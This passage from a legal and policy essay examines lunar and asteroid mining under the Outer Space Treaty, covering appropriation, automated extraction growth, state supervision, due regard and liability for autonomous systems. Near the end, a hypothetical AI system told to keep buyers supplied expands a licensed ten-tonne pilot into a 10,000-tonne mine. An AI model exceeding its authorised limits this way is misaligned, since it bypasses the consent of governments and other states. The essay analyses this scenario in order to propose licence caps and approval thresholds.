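Under both readings, no state may take the land itself, but an operator can hold land without claiming it. The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.54 degrees, so the Sun stays near the horizon at the poles, and a few ridges and crater rims, called the Peaks of Eternal Light, are lit almost all the time. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) estimates their total area at about one square kilometre of the Moon's roughly 38 million. Near the south pole, the patches that are sunlit more than 70 per cent of the time cover only a few hundred square metres each. For panels raised ten metres above the ground, one area of about 200 by 500 metres would have light more than 90 per cent of the time.

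The peaks are valuable because they could supply nearly constant power close to the dark craters that hold ice. Elvis and colleagues imagine a telescope made of a bare wire at least 100 metres long. A small rover could unroll it along a ridge, where it would record the Sun's long radio waves without interruption. Any electrical equipment nearby would drown out the signal, and a passing vehicle could knock over the wire's supports.

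Article XII of the treaty opens every station and installation on the Moon to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis. Visitors must give notice so that their hosts can avoid "interference with normal operations". Any visit would interfere with this telescope, so its owner could invoke both Article XII and the duty of due regard to keep others off the ridge. Other states could request consultations under Article IX, but no body exists to decide the dispute. The owner might then trade access for concessions elsewhere.

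No material leaves the ground in this example, so the distinction between land and extracted ice doesn't help. The question is whether Article II forbids only claims or also control that has the same effect. If it forbade only claims, any state could evade it by denying that it was making one. The drafters listed "use or occupation" separately from "claim of sovereignty", which suggests that a state can appropriate ground by holding it. But every instrument occupies the spot where it stands, and nobody thinks that each lander has appropriated its landing site. Whether occupation amounts to appropriation depends on how long it lasts and how scarce such sites are. A telescope that ran for two years on one of many similar ridges would be a use, but one that stayed for fifty years on the only good ridge would be very hard to distinguish from ownership.

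Elvis and colleagues propose time-limited licences for the peaks, possibly with compensation for states that lose the chance to use them. They also suggest asking whether an experiment's effect on the site is proportionate to its scientific aim. This test could expose a telescope that was mainly a pretext for occupying a peak. The court in the whaling case asked a similar question when it found that Japan was killing more whales than its research aims could justify.

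The problem may arise soon. NASA (2026) announced rover contracts in May for its planned Moon Base at the south pole, where the best-lit ground is scarce. Solar panels there could crowd out neighbours just as a telescope could, because they would cast long shadows. With the Sun no more than 1.54 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre mast on level ground casts a shadow at least 370 metres long.

### An asteroid consumed whole

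A mine on the Moon would remove only a tiny part of it, but a company could remove an entire small asteroid. An early plan for NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission, a research project, was to enclose an asteroid up to about ten metres across in a bag and tow it into orbit around the Moon. NASA later chose to fetch a boulder from a larger asteroid instead, and the government cancelled the mission in 2017.

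An asteroid ten metres across might weigh about 1,000 tonnes. If a company removed ten tonnes a day and owned each load as it came off, the asteroid would be gone after 100 days. The company would own all of its material without ever having claimed the asteroid itself.

One way around the ban on appropriation is to argue that a small asteroid is not a celestial body. The Space Review quotes a definition that covers only natural objects "which cannot be artificially moved from their natural orbits". The treaty does not contain this definition, and adopting it would mean that fewer objects were protected as engines improved. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and changed its orbit around a larger asteroid. It would be strange if that impact had removed Dimorphos from the protection of Article II.

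Another approach is to limit extraction to a fixed share of each body, such as half. A company would then break the rule by taking 501 tonnes from the small asteroid, but could take all the ice from the Moon's craters without coming near the limit.

A test based on whether mining excludes others fits the treaty better, because Article I guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Anyone may still visit a crater after its ice is gone, so removing the ice is harder to call appropriation, though it may breach the duties to benefit all countries and to show due regard. But a company that consumes an entire asteroid leaves no area to visit, so under this test it has appropriated the body. Defenders of mining could answer that many similar asteroids remain, but Article II protects each celestial body and makes no exception for common ones.

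The Artemis Accords leave room for such a limit, but no government has yet said where it lies.

### How far each reading is supported

The permissive reading is better supported for ordinary extraction. It explains the list of means in Article II, keeps the freedom of use meaningful, and matches the Moon Agreement, the treatment of lunar samples and the stated view of the Accords' signatories. Pershing agrees with Hobe and de Man that most scholars accept it. Radi, writing later, still called the legality of space mining "highly controversial among states and experts alike". No court has ruled on the question, and no company has yet sold ice mined from a celestial body.

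The restrictive reading, as a ban on all commercial taking, depends heavily on a few remarks from 1966 and the protests of a minority of states. It is much stronger as a limit on taking. An operator would in effect appropriate a scarce site by keeping others away for decades, or a whole body by consuming it. The ice company would probably not breach Article II by selling its first tank of water, but it might by holding the only accessible deposit until it was empty.

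Companies will probably next seek rights over ice they have not yet dug, because investors who pay to find a deposit will want to keep rivals away from it. The Building Blocks, written by an expert group in The Hague, propose "priority rights" to search for and recover resources, limited in area and time and entered in an international register. Radi observes that such a right makes sense only if its holder can own the resources, and that it also restricts other states' freedom of use. The permissive reading does not easily cover this right, because its defenders distinguish what a miner has removed from what is still in the ground. Pershing expects economic pressure to erode that distinction too, and wants states to agree first on an international leasing system modelled on the law of the sea.

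## How large, fast and irreversible could automated extraction be?

A lease on a lunar crater matters much more if miners can empty the crater before the lease expires than if they take only a few kilograms of ice. So far people have taken only samples. Apollo astronauts and Soviet and Chinese probes have brought back about 386 kilograms of material from the Moon, and Japanese and American probes about 127 grams from the asteroids Ryugu and Bennu. On Mars, a NASA experiment called MOXIE made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

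*Moon Mining* (2026), a December review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the necessary technologies in a working lunar mine. In March 2025 NASA tested a drill on the Moon, but the test ended early because the spacecraft carrying the drill had fallen on its side in a crater. Tests of an electric dust shield and an instrument for analysing soil went better.

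### The plans of 2025 and 2026

Interlune, which has nearly $500 million in helium-3 orders, has given the most figures for its plans. It built a full-scale prototype excavator with the machinery maker Vermeer, and Payload's *Interlune Unveils Prototype Lunar Helium-3 Excavator* gives its capacity as 100 tonnes of regolith an hour. The machine would remove rocks, crush the soil to dust and separate out the gas. According to SpaceNews, it would carry vision sensors and ground-penetrating radar. The technology site Refractor reports that Interlune plans a mission to measure helium-3 concentrations in 2027, a pilot plant on the Moon by 2029, and full harvesting perhaps in the early 2030s. SatNews' *Interlune Secures $6.9 Million NASA Contract for Lunar Resource Extraction* (2026) reports that NASA is paying the company $6.9 million to develop equipment that extracts and measures helium-3 and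 hydrogen.

*A long-shot plan to mine the Moon* puts the excavator's yield at about 20 kilograms of helium-3 a year, which looks optimistic. Soil that the Apollo astronauts collected contained at most about 15 parts per billion. At that concentration, a machine that took in 100 tonnes an hour without stopping would process 876,000 tonnes a year and recover 13 kilograms, even if it captured every atom. If it stopped during the two-week lunar night, it would recover about half as much.

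Plans for ice and oxygen are less advanced. NASA intends to send its VIPER rover to the south pole in late 2027 to map the ice. On Earth, the agency has tested an autonomous excavator and a system that uses sunlight to make carbon monoxide from simulated lunar soil, a step towards making fuel. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that eight companies will compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries to NASA's Moon Base. Robots would survey the south pole first, and power, cargo and communications systems would follow between 2029 and 2032. This infrastructure timetable includes no targets for ice production. David Kornuta and colleagues estimated in a 2019 study that meeting near-term demand for lunar rocket fuel would take about 2,450 tonnes of water a year.

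Asteroid mining has gone worse. The Californian company AstroForge, which hopes to mine platinum-group metals, launched a probe called Odin in February 2025 to photograph a target asteroid, but lost contact with it within days. Three months later, China launched Tianwen-2 to bring back a sample, probably weighing grams, from a small asteroid near the Earth.

SpaceX's plan is by far the largest and has no date. The company told investors in 2026 that it intends to build factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites from lunar materials and chips shipped from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher would throw the satellites into space without rockets. SpaceX has also applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, which suggests the scale of demand it has in mind. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build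 satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk, the company's chief executive, told investors in August that robots would largely staff the factories and that this would happen "faster than you think".

City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes SpaceX's hope that a lunar presence will enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". SpaceX did not give a tonnage, but if each kilogram of satellite supplied 100 watts, adding a terawatt a year would take roughly 10 million tonnes of finished satellites a year. That is about what a medium-sized iron-ore mine produces on Earth, and roughly 26 million times the mass of everything people have brought back from the Moon.

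### What changes when nobody has to go along

Earlier plans for space industry depended on a human workforce. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, cites two earlier assessments. In the 1980s the physicist Gerard O'Neill thought an orbiting colony would be profitable only if it had more than 10,000 people to do the manufacturing. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin judged human-tended factories on the Moon impractical, largely because growing the workers' food would take too much energy.

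Robots need power and spare parts but no air, food or journey home. A company can therefore start with a few tonnes of equipment, send machines to places people could hardly reach, and leave them there for as long as they work. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth can steer a robot there, though on the far side a satellite must relay the signal. The round trip to the asteroid belt takes from about 20 minutes to more than an hour, so machines there have to respond to unexpected events without waiting for instructions.

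Metzger and colleagues ranked robots by comparing them with animals. They thought a lunar industry would need only "mouse-level" robots, which learn from success and failure, and expected these by about 2030. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that language models already run robot arms and fly drones, though he considers current AI still far from able to do every human job.

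### Industry that builds more of itself

Automation has its largest effect when machines help to make more machines. Metzger and colleagues modelled this for the Moon in a spreadsheet with six generations of equipment. The first generation weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It turns 20 kilograms of regolith an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. The second generation is cruder and 2.5 times heavier because only poor alloys are available to build it. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third to 100 per cent in the sixth.

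In the slower version of the model, operators land 12 tonnes over about 20 years and end with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes and end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues then suppose that the industry moves to the asteroids and triples every year. It would use more energy than the United States after 11 years and about a million times as much after 23.

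These results depend on a few inputs. If solar power were available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent, growth would fall more than tenfold. With the 3D printers then on sale, each generation might need ten years to build the next instead of two. If the robots worked at a third of the assumed speed, operators would have to land about 83 tonnes. The team also left out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people on Earth to steer it.

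Computer chips are another difficulty, because if the Moon's factories had to import them, the mass of chips launched would grow as fast as the factories did. Engineers call the ability to make everything on site "closure", and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes that a lunar system reaches full physical closure only with added material from asteroids. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that robots could install solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors on the Moon well before they could manufacture the working parts.

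*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* also sets out what growth depends on. Suppose that factories produce new plant equal to a fraction *u* of their own mass each year, reinvest a share *β* of it, and lose a fraction *δ* of their plant to wear. Their mass then grows at a rate of *βu* − *δ*. In an invented example, factories that make their own mass every year, reinvest half and lose a tenth grow at a rate of 0.4 a year and double in about 21 months. If abrasive dust cut the machines' life from ten years to two, *δ* would rise to 0.5 and growth would stop.

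Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated that a fully automated economy on Earth could double its physical output about once a year. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced the cost of workers with the cost of robots and chips. Doubling would take longer with construction delays, but still less than two years, and an economy without fossil fuels would take nearly two years. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, but that there are no new inventions.

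His estimate does not initially apply well to the Moon, where none of the 402 industries exists. It is more useful for estimating what a country with such an economy could launch. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) give a more cautious figure based on present factories, where robot production doubles about every three years on average. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but it was only about 16,000 in 2025, and the current supply of precision gears would cap it near 500,000 a year. They mostly leave out the possibility of robots building robots, so their figures describe the years before a self-expanding industry begins.

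### Cost, demand, energy and breakdowns

Many specialists in commercial space expect the lunar plans to fall far behind these schedules. Metzger and colleagues wrote that the work could begin immediately, yet nobody has landed any of the first-generation equipment. GAO notes that power, water and roads must come before any mine, and that NASA ranks lunar infrastructure as its greatest technical shortfall.

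SpaceX warned investors that its lunar industry relies on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires such warnings, and they protect companies from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers believe. Money has also been short. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that private investment in space fell from $18 billion in 2021 to $5.9 billion in 2024. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a value of $1.77 trillion, which has eased the shortage for at least one company.

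Demand is a harder problem. In *Building the Foundation for the In-Space Economy*, Meyerson (2026), who runs Interlune, says helium-3 sells for up to $20 million a kilogram. He told Payload that it was "the only thing in the universe that's priced high enough" to fetch from space and sell on Earth. If he is right, ice and metals need buyers in space, and those buyers will come only if fuel and materials are already cheap there.

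The market for helium-3 is also small. Twenty kilograms of the gas fills nearly 150,000 litres at ordinary pressure, while Interlune's largest announced order, from the refrigeration company Bluefors, is for up to 10,000 litres a year. A few excavators could produce far more than buyers need and lower the price that made mining worthwhile.

Energy limits what a mine can do. The older method of extracting helium-3 heats the soil by about 700 degrees Celsius. Heating 100 tonnes an hour this way would take about 16 megawatts, more than a hundred times what the International Space Station's solar arrays supply. Crushing the soil instead should take less energy, but Interlune has not yet demonstrated this on the Moon. Solar-powered equipment would also need stored energy for the two-week lunar night, or a small nuclear reactor could replace solar power.

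Machines on the Moon must survive temperatures from about −250 to 150 degrees Celsius, with nobody there to repair them. Several recent lunar landers have crashed or tipped over, so a company cannot yet count on its equipment arriving intact.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will extract large quantities in the early 2030s. They apply less to later decades, because cheaper launches and more reliable robots would reduce each obstacle.

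### Three doublings

Elvis and Milligan pointed out that once miners have extracted one eighth of a resource, three more doublings of the total extracted would exhaust it. People who noticed at that point would have 60 years left at the 20-year doubling time Elvis and Milligan used, but three years if the total doubled annually.

The same arithmetic applies to lunar ice, with Kornuta's 2,450 tonnes of water a year as the starting rate and McDowell's rough figure of a billion tonnes as the stock.

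| Doubling time | Basis for the figure | Years until the ice is gone | Years left once an eighth is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Constant output | About 408,000 | About 357,000 |
| 20 years | Elvis and Milligan | 276 | 60 |
| 3 years | Average for robot production, Denain and Rivière | 50 | 9 |
| 1 year | Automated economy on Earth, Binder | 18 | 3 |
| Under 8 months | Mature space industry, Metzger and colleagues | 12 | 2 |

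Actual mining would not follow these curves to the end, because miners would take the easiest ice first and then slow down. They could also recycle water or fetch it from asteroids, and demand for ice might grow more slowly than industry as a whole. The result depends strongly on the growth rate, as the table shows. With a one-year doubling time, a deposit ten times larger would last only a little over three years longer.

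States make treaties much more slowly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entered into force in 1994, 27 years after Arvid Pardo's speech on the seabed. If a lunar treaty took as long, miners in the one-year case would have emptied the craters nine years before it took effect. COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee took up space resources in 2017 and hopes to finish non-binding principles in 2027. An industry that doubled every year over that decade would grow about a thousandfold.

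If the total mined doubled every year, governments that waited until an eighth of the ice was gone would have about three sessions in which to agree before the rest went, because the subcommittee meets once a year. To have ten years, they would need to start when miners had taken only a thousandth, when the mine would look harmless and its owners would argue that it was. If the total doubled every three years, starting at an eighth would leave nine years, which is just about enough time to agree on one more set of principles.

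Extraction may not grow quickly, and governments can act before it does. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a lunar factory that doubles in under a year could become a large colony within two decades, while one that takes many years to double would still be growing very slowly. Regulators could therefore get earlier warning by tracking how quickly a site's equipment multiplies than by measuring how much ice it has removed.

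### How much energy there is

Energy need not limit industry away from the Earth, because almost all sunlight misses the planet. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius, *d*, is the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc whose radius, *R*, is 6,371 kilometres. The sphere's area is 4π*d*² and the disc's is π*R*², so the Sun emits 4(*d*/*R*)² times as much light as reaches the Earth, or about 2.2 billion times as much.

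People now use about 20 terawatts of power. After 13 doublings, that would match all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and after another 31 it would match the Sun's total output. Those 44 doublings would take 880 years if each took 20 years, or 44 years if each took one.

Collecting that energy would consume whole celestial bodies. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described machines that would dismantle Mercury to build solar collectors, with each batch powering the construction of the next. They assumed each round took five years and calculated that most of the planet would be gone in about three decades. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* called five years extremely conservative for an industry run by capable robots. Nobody has built any part of such a system, so both figures are guesses about engineering. If one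 could be built, miners could use up entire planets as well as small asteroids.

### What runs out, and what nobody can repair

Most lunar materials are plentiful. SpaceX put the Moon's stock of certain rare materials at "exceeding one million tons", which Meyerson (2026), in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive*, takes to mean helium-3. A single excavator collecting 20 kilograms a year would need 50 million years to collect one million tons. Ordinary regolith is far more abundant, and even SpaceX's satellites would use a negligible fraction of it.

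The Moon's polar ice is scarce, and so are the sunlit ridges beside it. The ice also contains carbon and nitrogen, which are rare elsewhere on the Moon and which the industry proposed by Metzger and colleagues would need for plastics and rubber. They call the ice a limited resource and want industry to move to the asteroids as quickly as possible. A self-expanding industry would therefore draw first on the supply that is easiest to exhaust, and people on the Moon could not replace it with the plentiful metals in the asteroid belt.

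Some abundant materials are also effectively non-renewable. The solar wind deposited the Moon's helium-3, and if a million tonnes built up over four billion years, the Moon retained an average of a quarter of a kilogram a year. One excavator would remove many times that each year, which is harmless only because the stock is so large.

Changes to the ground also last, because the Moon has no wind or rain and tiny meteorites wear its surface down by only about a millimetre in a million years. If Interlune's excavator dug three metres deep, it would turn over about 0.16 square kilometres a year, a small fraction of the Moon's 38 million. The excavator would put the soil back, but without the layers that record the Moon's history.

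Dust from rocket landings can damage equipment beyond the mine. On the Moon, there is no air to slow the soil blown away by a landing rocket, so it can travel at more than a kilometre a second. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an older American probe. The astronauts brought parts of the probe home, and researchers found that the landing had sandblasted those parts. Building landing pads and landing farther from other equipment would prevent most of this damage.

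Small asteroids have very weak gravity, so loose material escapes easily. On an isolated body the size of Dimorphos, anything moving faster than about nine centimetres a second would escape. When NASA struck Dimorphos in 2022, the impact threw out at least 1,000 tonnes of rock. Miners would dig far more gently, but they would also handle much more material, and some of it could escape unless they enclosed the asteroid. Javier Roa and Casey Handmer estimated in 2015 that about five per cent of the debris escaping from an asteroid parked near the Moon would reach regions that satellites cross.

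The shadowed craters are the most vulnerable places, and miners could harm them without touching them. When NASA crashed a rocket stage into one in 2009, the plume contained about 5.6 per cent water by mass, along with other frozen gases that may be billions of years old. In 2020 Parvathy Prem and colleagues simulated an Apollo-sized lander touching down near the south pole. Water vapour from its exhaust spread around the whole Moon within hours, and about a fifth eventually froze near the poles. In a 2025 simulation, Francisca Paiva and Silvio Sinibaldi found that more than half of the methane from a European lander's exhaust could end up in the shadowed craters within seven lunar days, some of it at the opposite pole.

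Nobody could reliably tell the molecules that landers add to the ice from those already there. Even the traces left by a single lander can mislead a scientist looking for the chemistry that preceded life. A lander carrying telescopes pollutes the craters just as one carrying excavators does, so a cap on the tonnes that miners may take would not protect the ice's chemical record. Governments would have to limit landings, or at least collect samples of the ice before traffic increases.

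## Do the treaty's duties still work when machines run the operation?

A cap on landings or tonnage protects a crater only if someone can enforce it on a working mine. Under the Outer Space Treaty, that is the job of governments. Article VI makes a state answerable for its companies, and Article IX governs how it must treat other states. The Outer Space Institute's *Core Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2024), a paper by a network of space experts, lists authorisation, supervision, due regard and consultation as duties that apply whether or not mining counts as appropriation. The ice company's government therefore has these duties on either reading of Article II. But the treaty was written when people planned or steered nearly everything a spacecraft did, and an automated mine would make most of its own decisions.

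### Supervising a mine that chooses where to dig

In most fields, a state is not responsible for what private companies do unless it had a duty to prevent it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". Officials authorise a mission once, before launch, but must supervise it for as long as it lasts. The treaty does not specify how often they must check, what they must be able to see, or whether they must be able to stop the work.

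Licensing agencies have mostly relied on paperwork. American operators of Earth-imaging satellites certify once a year that they have complied with their licences, and the Commerce Department's proposed certificate could also rest on periodic declarations. Luxembourg's law requires ministers to supervise missions and to withdraw an authorisation if its conditions are no longer met. Yearly forms suit a satellite that does much the same thing every year, but if a mine doubled in size every year, each form would be out of date before the next was due.

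Officials could not review each decision. If 200 robots each chose a new spot to dig every ten minutes, they would make 28,800 choices a day. At five minutes per check, reviewing them all would take 300 officials working eight-hour shifts. Banking regulators have a similar problem and do not approve every loan. They limit how much a bank may risk, demand its records and can close it. A government could supervise a mine in the same way, by fixing the area and tonnage, checking that the machines stay within those limits, and keeping the ability to stop them. Article VI does not clearly demand more than this, but collecting a yearly form without the power to halt the robots would hardly count as continuing supervision.

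On the Moon, delays by officials would matter more than signal delays. An excavator that digs 100 tonnes an hour would dig about 70 kilograms during a signal's 2.5-second round trip, but 16,800 tonnes if the ministry took a week to react. In the asteroid belt, where the round trip can take an hour, it could dig 100 tonnes before even an immediate order to stop arrived. Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, in *Space Liability*, expect that some deep-space missions will be possible only without human control. Governments would then have to supervise mainly through limits set before launch. For example, the machines could stop at a fixed tonnage unless they received a new authorisation, so a lost message would leave the mine idle.

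Engineers have only begun to work out how to build in such limits. The Moon Village Association scheduled a project for April 2025 to October 2026 to define requirements that would make autonomous lunar systems comply with the rules by design.

It is also unclear which government must supervise, because the treaty does not define "appropriate State Party". Most writers think it includes at least the state with jurisdiction over the spacecraft. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, describes a hypothetical satellite that one state operates using AI from a company in a second state, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible, because it may be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Other members chose the state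 that deploys and controls the spacecraft, and the group left the question open.

For a mine, the second answer is more practical, because the operator's government can order the robots to stop, while the developer may know little about the site. Martin and Freeland likewise note that the state that registers a space object keeps control over it, including any AI components. But the first member identified a gap in oversight. A software update could change where the robots dig or how much risk they take, and the licensing government might never hear of it unless the licence required the operator to report updates.

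### Due regard and contamination

Article IX requires states to conduct all their activities in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties" (text reproduced in American Branch of the International Law Association, 2023). In *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, Listner suggests asking what a reasonably prudent state would do in the same activity. He adds that politics would influence the answer, since rivals rarely agree on what is reasonable.

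An autonomous system needs something more definite. If an excavator meets another country's rover on a narrow ridge, its software must already contain a rule for which one gives way. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, doubts it would be easy to train a machine to show due regard while states have no common rules of conduct. Each operator would have to write its own rules, and a robot might show due regard by one country's standard but obstruct everyone by another's. The IISL group does identify one clear limit. A state could not use AI to set up a perimeter and keep others out, because Article II forbids that kind of control however the state exercises it.

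The duty to avoid harmful contamination is easier to apply to machine-run operations, since engineers can clean a spacecraft and list its materials before launch. However, the sentence that creates this duty covers "studies" and "exploration", while the sentence on due regard covers "exploration and use". A mining company could argue that selling ice is use, and therefore outside the contamination rule. Listner reads the rule as protecting scientific research, not the environment for its own sake. On that view, it would cover exhaust that spoils the chemical record in a crater, but probably not removing the ice alone.

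### A duty to talk

The consultation rule grew out of Project West Ford, an American experiment to put a belt of tiny copper needles around the Earth to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared that the needles would spoil their observations, and the Soviet Union protested at the UN. The first batch, launched in October 1961, failed to spread out properly. The United States agreed to consult before similar experiments, and a second batch in May 1963 worked without harming astronomy.

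Article IX turned this arrangement into two rules. A state must consult before going ahead if it has reason to believe that its planned activity "would cause potentially harmful interference" with the activities of others. A state that expects such interference from someone else's plans may request consultation. Listner calls the word "potentially" a hair trigger, because almost any activity could conceivably interfere with another. In practice, the state planning the activity judges whether it must consult.

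Neither rule lets a state block another state's activities. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of solar power satellites, found that Article IX creates a firm duty to consult but "does not constitute a veto". A state that refused to consult at all would breach the treaty, and others could turn to the UN Charter's procedures for settling disputes. The blog Ground Based Space Matters says that Article IX does not expressly require a state to avoid harmful interference, only to consult about it. That is true of the consultation sentences, but a state that heard a serious objection and ignored it might still fail to show due regard.

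No state has ever formally used either rule. Schrogl (2026), in *“Due Regard” in Outer Space*, reports that in almost 60 years no party has formally invoked due regard or requested consultation under Article IX. Schrogl once chaired COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee. The closest cases fell short:

- In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Japan asked for confirmation, but only after the test, when there was no longer a plan to consult about. China said it had alerted Japan and the United States, without mentioning Article IX.
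- In December 2021 China complained to the UN Secretary-General that SpaceX satellites had twice come dangerously close to its space station. It cited Article V, on the safety of astronauts, instead.

Listner thinks governments deliberately avoid the article because a rival could use the same procedure to pry into their military projects. This explains the silence about weapons tests better than it would explain silence about a commercial mine, where a government has fewer secrets to protect.

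Lunar traffic may soon test the rule. Brookings' *‘Due Regard’ and the Evolving Law of Outer Space Operations* (2026) summarises a session at which the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon said that dozens of missions were planned by 2030, most to the south pole, and that dust from their landings would probably reach one another's equipment. COPUOS set up an action team on lunar consultation in 2024. The Space Review's *International lunar consultations* (2026) reports that ten states asked the team in April 2026 to discuss a formal mechanism and test it in simulations. By June the members had agreed only to keep discussing whether to have one. Delegates also spent considerable time discussing the difference between "sharing" information and "exchanging" it. The team's final report is due in 2027.

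Automation makes it harder to consult in time. Article IX concerns activities that a state has planned. If the mining system decides to enter a neighbouring crater the next day, no official has a plan to consult about, and the government may have no reason to expect interference because it does not know about the move. Consultation could still work if it took place before the first robot landed and covered the largest area and tonnage the system could reach under its licence, since other governments need to know how large the mine could become.

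Schrogl proposes asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on due regard, and perhaps also on non-appropriation. The opinion would not bind states, and it would take time. The General Assembly requested the court's opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025.

### Who pays when an autonomous system does damage

Suppose one of the company's excavators drives over another country's seismometer. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state pays for damage its space object causes on the Moon or elsewhere in space only if the damage was due to its fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, it pays regardless of fault. The launching states are those that launch the object, arrange its launch, or provide the territory or facility used for it.

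The country that lost its seismometer must prove fault, although most of the evidence is on the other side's computers. The convention does not define fault. Li (2024), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, explains that the drafters deliberately left out a standard of care because accidents in space seemed unlikely and a dispute over the standard could have delayed the treaty. Li warns that a state could now argue that it breached no standard because the machine acted on its own. JURIST's *The Lunar Jurisdictional Trap* raises the same worry and calls for strict liability, meaning payment without proof of fault, for autonomous space systems.

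Chatzipanagiotis answers part of this question well. The state remains responsible when the machine decides, because a company under the state's jurisdiction still owns and operates the machine. The fault then lies in what people did beforehand, such as training the system on poor data, testing it too little, skipping an update, or leaving no way for a human to intervene. At a minimum, Chatzipanagiotis would find fault where a reasonable person operating a conventional machine would probably have avoided the damage.

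Causation is harder to prove. The claimant must show that the damage was a foreseeable result of the fault, and nobody may have been able to foresee a learning system's particular choice. Chatzipanagiotis concludes that some victims will have no claim, but this may give too much weight to the particular choice. A company that deploys an unpredictable system beside other people's equipment can foresee that the system will sometimes go wrong, even if it cannot say when. Courts on Earth often treat releasing an uncontrolled danger as the careless act, and a claims body could do the same.

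Several companies may have built, trained, updated and run the system, which makes it hard to trace damage to any one of them. Hurova calls this the "problem of many hands". It matters less to another government, which can claim from any launching state and leave the companies to work out who pays. It matters more if the developer's country took no part in the launch and so owes nothing. Li would extend the definition of a launching state to cover whoever controls the AI, including private companies.

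Li would also classify systems by how far humans can override them and require the most autonomous ones to meet stricter standards. Chatzipanagiotis prefers non-binding technical standards and insurance because he considers amending the treaties unrealistic. He also opposes strict liability between states that are both active in space, because both have accepted similar risks. That argument is stronger when one mining company damages another's equipment than when it damages a small country's only scientific instrument.

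States have rarely used the convention. Schrogl notes that they have never set up the claims commission it describes. After a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one in 2009, neither government brought a claim under the convention.

None of this covers the crater itself. The convention defines damage as harm to people or loss of property, and Article II bars states from owning the ground. A company that crushed a seismometer might have to pay for it, but would owe nothing under the convention for removing all the ice from the crater beside it. Another state could still argue that the mining breached Article IX, since a state can break an international obligation without causing damage that can be priced. The complaining state would have to show which obligation covered the loss of ice, and would face the earlier difficulties with due regard and contamination.

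### A ten-tonne pilot that becomes a mine

A government licenses the ice company to run a pilot to take ten tonnes of ice from one crater. The company tells its AI system to keep fuel buyers supplied and gives it a budget for more equipment. Orders grow, so the system lands more excavators and extends the pit. The total mined doubles every three months. The company's first annual report shows 160 tonnes and the second shows 2,560. Halfway through the third year, the total passes 10,000 tonnes, a thousand times what the pilot was meant to take.

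The company's managers could argue that the government approved the system, and that ten tonnes described only its first phase. The government could reply that it approved only ten tonnes. If the licence sets a limit, the government is right and the other 9,990 tonnes are unlicensed. If the licence only describes the project, the dispute may depend on what officials did when the first report arrived. If the ministry saw the figure of 160 tonnes, collected its fee and didn't object, it would find it harder to insist later that it had never agreed.

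Consent is easier to settle than legal authorisation. The minister agreed to ten tonnes from one crater, and nobody with the authority to decide agreed to ten thousand. The system had no authority of its own, and the managers who set its goal could not pass on a permission they had never received. The government must still answer to other states for the whole mine, including the expansion it did not decide on, because Article VI makes it responsible for the activity, whatever the licence says.

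Other states agreed to even less. A government notified of a ten-tonne pilot had little reason to ask for consultation, since ten tonnes is 0.001 per cent of a million-tonne deposit. Its silence cannot count as accepting an operation that took a thousand times as much.

An operation can expand a thousandfold through 73 successive increases of 10%, and an official who compared each increase only with the previous one would see nothing alarming.

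### Licence terms that would keep consent up to date

The simplest protection is a cap on total tonnage that the machines enforce, so that excavators stop at ten tonnes. The count should cover the whole deposit and every company under the same control. Otherwise an operator could avoid the cap by opening a second pilot next to the first.

A government could then require new approval at set thresholds, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. In the example above, the company would have needed permission three times before it reached 10,000 tonnes. The government could also require approval before a company enters a new crater, changes the software that plans the digging, or lands machines that can build other machines. The International Seabed Authority already has a similar rule. A company with an exploration contract may search and test but needs separate approval to mine commercially.

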